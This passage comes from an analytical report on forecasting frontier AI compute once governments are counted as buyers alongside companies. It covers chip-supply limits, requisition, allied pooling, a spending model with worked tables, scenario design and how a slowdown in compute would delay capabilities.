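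For the next year or so, ε is probably low. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output. A determined buyer could therefore outbid phone makers for processors, but could get little extra memory or packaging by outbidding buyers outside the AI industry. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and describes all three major suppliers as effectively sold out.

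Worldwide capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Adding $244 billion would raise chip output by only 4% or 5% if the price elasticity of chip supply (ε) is 0.25, and by 12% if it is 1. Over four or five years, manufacturers could build new factories and increase output further. These figures also assume that private budgets stay fixed, but companies that expected to lose a race could bid more, while others might give up.

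The buyer also needs somewhere to put the chips. According to Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing, Anthropic used several developers partly because each already controlled sites with a grid connection, permits and equipment, not just empty land. A government that bought chips faster than it could find such sites would have to leave some chips in storage.

Some of the work can't be done in parallel, however much money a project spends. Developers usually test a new training method on smaller runs first, because problems can appear at large scale that were invisible at small scale. Berg and Ho mention GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that took longer and needed much more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. Going from Grok 4's compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be a 400-fold increase. If a project did two trial runs on the way, each about ten times smaller than the next, and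 spent 100 days training and 100 days studying each one, the trial runs would add 13 months, more than half of the two-year lead.

Training data could be another limit. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the available data would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP by 2030. The low end is less than a third of Berg and Ho's run.

### Requisition and a war over Taiwan

A government doesn't have to outbid companies if it can have its orders filled first. The Defense Production Act lets the US government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority for scarce materials. Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

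A government with first claim on all new US chips could control most of the country's compute within about a year, without seizing any data centers, because the supply of chips is growing so fast. When the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, the chips added that year make up about 60% of the stock at the end. This priority would not increase the number of chips produced, and the government would still need the companies' buildings and electricity to run the chips.

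The government could also rent computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost $130 billion, compared with $732 billion for the three years of purchases that Berg and Ho describe. The true price would be much higher, since companies would want compensation for lost customers. But Epoch AI finds that five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the government could get most of what it wanted from a few owners.

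A war over Taiwan would widen the difference between buying new chips and pooling existing ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, so new money would buy very few of them if its factories stopped. Pooling would still work, because the 29 million H100-equivalents that should be running in the United States at the end of 2026 are enough for Berg and Ho's headline run even if no more arrive. But the country would lose the expected growth to 77 million a year later, and it would have trouble replacing chips that failed.

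A war is also one of the few events that might persuade a government to requisition chips. That government's rival could be in a worse position. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to shocks in semiconductor supply at 2.7 times that of the United States, though this figure covers the whole economy, not just AI.

### Pooling with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. It would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which a company leads the work, allies pay part of the cost, and the United States keeps control and benefits most. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security.

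The partnership would start with a pilot project. Companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so members would commit in advance to buying the next one. If the pilot succeeded, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Eventually, manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips first or only to the partnership, and private developers would join or work with smaller models. Allocating chips this way would consolidate AI development without nationalization, which Belfield considers very unlikely because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars or expropriate the owners.

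Allies would add few chips of their own. If 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, everyone else has about 18%. Even if all of those countries joined, the American pool would grow by only a quarter, which is less than two months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. Allies matter more as suppliers, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain. Belfield argues that they could slow a purely American project by withholding their support. They could also share the cost, but doubling the budget would not by itself end the shortage of memory and packaging. The advance orders might help with that, because they would give manufacturers a reason to expand before the chips were needed.

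In Belfield's judgment, the allied project ranks above a private or a purely national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria, but last on feasibility. The case for sharing costs has weakened since 2024. Belfield thought then that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", but four companies now spend more than $700 billion a year combined.

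The staged plan is easier for governments to accept than Berg and Ho's three-year sprint, and it leaves time for trial runs. It also delays consolidation, probably by several years, until after the pilot and at least one larger cluster. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry, the partnership will by then have much less compute to pool from outside the largest companies.

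## How to put non-commercial actors into a forecasting model

A compute forecast can treat governments and companies in the same way. Each year, every actor spends the smallest of three amounts:

spending = min(W, F, M)

W is what the actor wants to spend, the S* of the earlier theory. F is the most it can pay. For a government, this is its fiscal ceiling. For a company, it is its own funds plus whatever lenders will provide. M is the most it can spend on chips, given manufacturers' output and export rules. The next step turns dollars into compute:

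compute = spending × e × P

Here e is conversion efficiency and P is the FLOP per dollar of the most efficient company. A government project also has a probability c of being cancelled at each yearly review, so its chance of surviving n reviews is (1 − c)^n. The frontier is the compute of the largest single actor, because rivals don't train models together. All actors buy from the same supply of chips, so one actor's purchases can reduce another's.

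China shows why the model needs all three limits. A fiscal ceiling of 0.4% of GDP would let its government spend about $80 billion a year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to make only 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for Huawei's best chip, they would cost $30 billion. Nvidia's chips deliver about 3.4 times as much performance per dollar, so e is 0.29 and the $30 billion buys as much compute as $9 billion spent on Nvidia chips. Other Chinese chipmakers and foreign chips add to this compute, but doubling the fiscal ceiling would not.

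China's W may also be below its ceiling. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. If so, they could stop scaling well before they run out of money, even with unlimited chips.

An American decision to sell China the B30A, a weaker Nvidia chip proposed for the Chinese market, could change both M and e. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips, which would raise e to 0.83. If China could buy as many B30As as it wanted, $80 billion would buy as much computing power as $67 billion spent on Nvidia's best chips, more than seven times as much as in the Huawei case.

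### A company and a state

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company spends $200 billion a year on compute, roughly Google's capital expenditure for 2026. A state with a $30 trillion economy spends 0.4% of GDP, or $120 billion. Its conversion efficiency is 60%, so it gets as much compute as the company would for $72 billion.

| Case | Company | State | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend as planned | 200 | 72 | 200 |
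| The company cuts its spending | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| They combine their compute | 200 | 72 | 272 |

In the first case, the state spends $120 billion a year without moving the frontier at all. In the second, it sets the frontier because the company has retreated. In the third, the frontier rises by a factor of 1.36. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and at that rate the company would have made the same gain alone in

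ln 1.36 / ln 4 = 0.22 years

or under three months. If the state gave its money to the company, and the company spent it as efficiently as its own, the gain would be a factor of 1.6, or about four months.

With a cancellation rate of 15% a year, the state's project has a 44% chance of lasting five years. That rate is deliberately pessimistic. The earlier cases suggest a rate of 5%, which gives a 77% chance.

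### What sharing the chips changes

In the example so far, the state buys $120 billion of chips without affecting other buyers. Suppose instead that other buyers already spend $1 trillion a year and that a 1% rise in price increases the supply of chips by 0.25%, one of the values used earlier. The state's order then raises prices by about 9%, which reduces the company's compute from 200 to 183 and the state's from 72 to 66. If the state acts separately, its order sets the frontier back by a little over three weeks. If the two combine their compute, the frontier rises by a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.36.

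Forecasters can reasonably assume that government and commercial buyers outside China draw on the same supply of AI accelerators, because so few companies control it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators and that TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging.

Europe 2031 goes further and assumes that new European demand wouldn't increase world output at all. In its ambitious scenario, Europe raises its share of global AI compute from 5% to 15% by 2031. About nine of those ten percentage points come from the United States and 1.5 from China, with the world total unchanged.

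The fiscal ceiling helps check this scenario. Europe 2031 expects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031, so a 15% share would be 56 gigawatts, 35 more than its default forecast. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost $1.4 trillion. If European governments spent 0.4% of GDP every year for five years, they could pay for less than a third of that. Private investors would have to provide the rest, and they would apply their own stopping rules.

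### Old chips and late starts

The table compares what each actor buys in a year, but a company that cuts its spending still owns the chips it bought before. Suppose the state starts its program in the last year the company spends $200 billion, and the company spends $60 billion a year after that. Chips last five years, and performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Counting only chips bought from the program's first year on, the company has more computing power for three years after the cut, and the state narrowly passes it in the fourth. The state's program must therefore reach its fifth year, which has a 52% chance of happening if the cancellation rate is 15% a year and an 81% chance if it is 5%.

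Construction causes a similar delay. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build. If the company's budget kept growing by 70% a year, the recent rate for the largest cloud companies, it would reach about $610 billion by the time the state's first large site opened. The state's $72 billion worth of compute would then equal an eighth of the company's, down from a third. A forecaster should therefore count a state's compute from the year it can run, not the year the government announces it.

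### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, again ignoring the effect on chip prices. The last column shows how many months of fourfold growth the company would gain by combining its compute with the state's.

| Change | Company | State | Does the state lead? | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 72 | No | 2.7 months |
| State spends 0.1% of GDP | 200 | 18 | No | 0.7 months |
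| State spends 1% of GDP | 200 | 180 | No | 5.6 months |
| Conversion efficiency is 30% | 200 | 36 | No | 1.4 months |
| Conversion efficiency is 90% | 200 | 108 | No | 3.7 months |
| Export rules limit the state to $30 billion | 200 | 18 | No | 0.7 months |
| Company spends $60 billion | 60 | 72 | Yes | 6.8 months |
| Company spends $400 billion | 400 | 72 | No | 1.4 months |

The company's spending matters most. It would have to fall by 64% for the state to lead, a far deeper cut than Meta made after 2022. If the company kept spending $200 billion, the state would need to spend more than 1.1% of GDP at its current efficiency. Better efficiency alone would not be enough, because the state has only $120 billion to spend. Testing inputs one at a time misses some important combinations, however. For example, a state that spent 1% of GDP at 90% efficiency would lead.

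The risk of cancellation doesn't change how much a surviving project buys, but it matters more in longer-range forecasts. Raising the annual cancellation rate from 3% to 15% lowers a project's chance of lasting five years from 86% to 44%. Where supply limits purchases to less than the budget allows, as in China, the fiscal ceiling doesn't affect the forecast.

The share of compute that goes to one training run can reverse the ranking. If the company gives its final runs the 5% estimated earlier for OpenAI, they use 10 of its 200 units. If the state puts every chip into one 100-day run, that run uses 27% of the state's yearly compute, or nearly 20 units. The state then has the largest training run, even though its total compute is little more than a third of the company's.

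Forecasters disagree widely about this share. Clancy and Naugle cite nearly 70% for the part of AI data center capacity that recently went to training, while *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses 40% for 2025 and 2026. They disagree partly over what counts as training, which can include experiments, unreleased models and many small runs. A forecasting model should output total compute and the size of the largest run separately. A state that uses all its chips for one run may also get a worse AI model than the run's size suggests, because it has no chips left for the experiments that improve training methods.

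### Setting the ranges

Kumar and Manning offer a good method for handling uncertain inputs. For example, they needed the share of each year's training compute that the largest run uses. It was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022, so they allowed anything from 5% to 50%. They ran their model 1,000 times with different values drawn from ranges like this one and reported the middle 90% of the results. When they applied the model to 2020–2023, every observed number of large models fell within its 90% range, but they had set the input ranges partly from the same years, which weakens the test.

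The ranges for state spending come from the historical projects. The table applies those projects' shares of GDP to a $30 trillion economy and keeps conversion efficiency at 60%.

| Kind of project | Share of GDP a year | Spending | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current programs in Canada, India and the United Kingdom | 0.01% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| SAGE | 0.12–0.17% | $36–51 billion | $22–31 billion |
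| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak | 0.4% | $120 billion | $72 billion |
| Early nuclear arms race | About 1.5% | $450 billion | $270 billion |

Only the last would overtake a company spending $200 billion. The choice of comparison therefore matters more than the exact number in each row, so a forecaster should explain why an AI program would resemble SAGE more than the nuclear arms race, or the reverse.

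It's also better to draw the kind of project first and then its inputs. A program that starts in a military emergency probably has a large budget, secrecy and a low cancellation rate, so drawing each input separately would produce many strange combinations, such as an emergency program on a research budget. The nine historical projects in the earlier calculation are too few to estimate a separate cancellation rate for each kind, so a common range of 3–10% is the best available.

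Chip prices are the first of two kinds of evidence on conversion efficiency. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and that Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.88 times as much. Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while a government buying from Nvidia also pays Nvidia's profit. If chips are half the cost of the government's cluster and everything else costs both buyers the same, the government's efficiency is about 70% of Google's. The performance figures come from chip specifications, and software can widen or narrow the gap.

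Forecasters can also use the record of cost overruns to estimate how much compute a state's budget will buy. If a state with a fixed budget has the 73% average overrun for IT projects, it gets 58% of the compute it planned. With the 52% average for defense projects it gets 66%, and with the 120% average for nuclear power it gets 45%. Companies' projects overrun too, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the state's disadvantage. They also apply only if the budget stays fixed, since a government that covers the overrun gets the planned compute but spends more.

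### Why scenarios work better than an average

A government usually either starts a large project or doesn't. If there is a 5% chance each year that it will, the chance that it starts within five years is 23%. Multiplying the project's 72 units of compute by 23% gives an average of about 16 units, but the state won't have 16 units whether or not it starts the project.

A model that uses only average spending can also miss cases in which the state leads. Suppose the state spends $72 billion, while the company has an 80% chance of spending $200 billion and a 20% chance of spending $60 billion. The state then has a 20% chance of leading, and when it does, a forecast that leaves it out puts the frontier 17% too low. Averages hide this possibility because the company's average spending is $172 billion, far more than the state's.

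Separate scenarios avoid this problem. At least four are worth including:

- **Commercial growth:** companies keep expanding and the state remains a customer.
- **Commercial retreat:** companies cut their spending sharply and the state continues.
- **Consolidation:** the state gains control of chips that companies already own.
- **Restraint:** the state limits the largest training runs or blocks purchases.

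In the consolidation scenario, the leader can change without any increase in spending. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, kept China's share of world compute at about 13% but assumed the country would combine most of it in one national effort. China's compute devoted to AGI rose from 2% to 12% of the world total, while the leading American company still had 20%.

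Dean's starting point now looks too high. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 5% in H100-equivalents, though it is 11.5% in gigawatts because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Dean also counted chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, and the American rule of November 2026 restricts that use. A united Chinese effort would still be a big change for China, but it would start further behind than Dean assumed.

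### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

The model so far forecasts compute, but most people want to know what AI will be able to do. Whitfill and colleagues provide one way to translate compute into capability. They measure capability by "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. According to METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

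In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments, which also use compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of compute

where k is a constant that they estimate from past data. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon. Compute slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

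This result needs several assumptions:

- Time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective training compute, and keeps doing so beyond the range observed so far.
- Algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips.
- Developers keep dividing research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions.
- New compute improves algorithms and released models without a delay.

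Whitfill and colleagues tested the first assumption on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and test, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too little or too much data for their size. They don't consider this evidence decisive because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of the range.

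In the forecast based on OpenAI's spending projection, AI that completes month-long tasks is delayed by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. Harder goals are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. If the returns to compute level off, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The same rule gives a rough estimate for a company that freezes its budget. Compute would then grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the time horizon would double every 24 months instead of every seven.

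A state at its fiscal ceiling can raise the level of compute once, but it can't restore the old growth rate because it too must wait for chips to get cheaper. The 1.36-fold gain from combining the two projects equals 2.7 months of growth when compute grows fourfold a year, and more than nine months when it grows 1.49-fold. Non-commercial actors therefore matter most after commercial growth has slowed.

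The second assumption is the weakest. Whitfill and colleagues also modeled a case in which research labor helps improve algorithms. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI does a growing share of the research, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If the effective amount of research labor grew tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the loss would be only about 28% under the same formula. Those agents also run on compute, though, so their numbers couldn't keep growing that fast through a long slowdown.

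A forecaster should also check whether the original forecast already includes a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, wrote that growth in compute and human labor slows in later years of its model. Adding a separate halt for commercial reasons to that model could count the same slowdown twice.

### Signs that should change the inputs

| Sign | What to look for | What to change |
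|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | A law that provides tens of billions of dollars a year for AI training | Raise the state's spending, with compute arriving about two years later |
| Chip orders | Large deliveries to government sites or state-backed buyers | Raise the state's compute within about a year |
| Power contracts | A gigawatt or more for a site that the government controls | Set the date and maximum size of the project |
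| Loan guarantees | A treasury promises to repay a developer's lenders | Raise what the company can borrow, and delay its retreat |
| Requisition orders | Official orders that give a government project first claim on chips or data centers | Switch to the consolidation scenario |
| Secrecy | Funding moves into classified accounts, or large sites have no known user | Widen the range for the state's compute |

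An appropriation is an early sign that a state or military is scaling up AI, but the money can still go to weapons or ordinary software. A chip delivery comes later and is much stronger evidence. Forecasters can follow deliveries through two databases that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. One uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go, and the other, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, uses company disclosures to track sales.

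Forecasters can also check official ambitions against individual data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. A Chinese site several times the size of Horinger would be a reason to raise the estimate of what China can buy.

A company with a government loan guarantee can look like a profit-seeker with unusually patient lenders. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested a government "backstop" for the company's borrowing, and that OpenAI then said it didn't want one. A forecaster shouldn't change the model's inputs because of a suggestion like this. A signed guarantee would justify a change, because the company could then keep building after private lenders had lost confidence.

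Secrecy is the hardest sign to use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest had many ordinary users, so chips without a known user are weak evidence of a secret project. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been about 0.6% of the world total.

Forecasters should also watch for signs that companies are cutting their AI spending, since the company's spending matters most in the model. No such signs were visible in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described demand for AI output growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- to fourfold. With demand that strong, companies are limited more by chip supply than by their willingness to spend.

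### Does adding states just add guesswork?

Adding actors to a forecast could make it look more precise than it is, because each one brings several uncertain inputs. The past record gives some support to leaving other actors out. In 2019, companies had only about 40% of the total performance in Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer data, yet a forecast that considered only companies would have identified the builders of every frontier model since. But companies never pulled back from AI scaling in those years, so we can't tell from the record how such a forecast would do if they did.

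Leaving a state out of the forecast is also a guess, because it assumes the state has no effect. It helps to compare the error this causes with the errors already in the forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company retreats and a 77% chance that the state's project lasts long enough to matter. If both happen, the state raises the frontier by a factor of 1.2, which is equivalent to 5.5 months of growth when compute grows only 1.49-fold a year. Averaged over all cases, omitting the state causes an error of less than a month.

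Uncertainty about companies is much larger. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, it will be three times as high after three years. That difference equals ten months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study company spending first, and can leave the small sovereign AI programs out of a forecast of the frontier, because each has around 1% or less of the compute of the largest company.

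The strongest reason to include states is that a government could consolidate computing power. A training run using every AI chip in the United States could put a government roughly two years ahead, by the earlier estimate. Even a 5% chance of that shifts the average forecast by more than a month, and someone planning for the possibility needs the two-year figure. The forecaster can publish the company-only result alongside each state scenario and its assumed probability, so that readers who think 5% is too high can substitute their own number.
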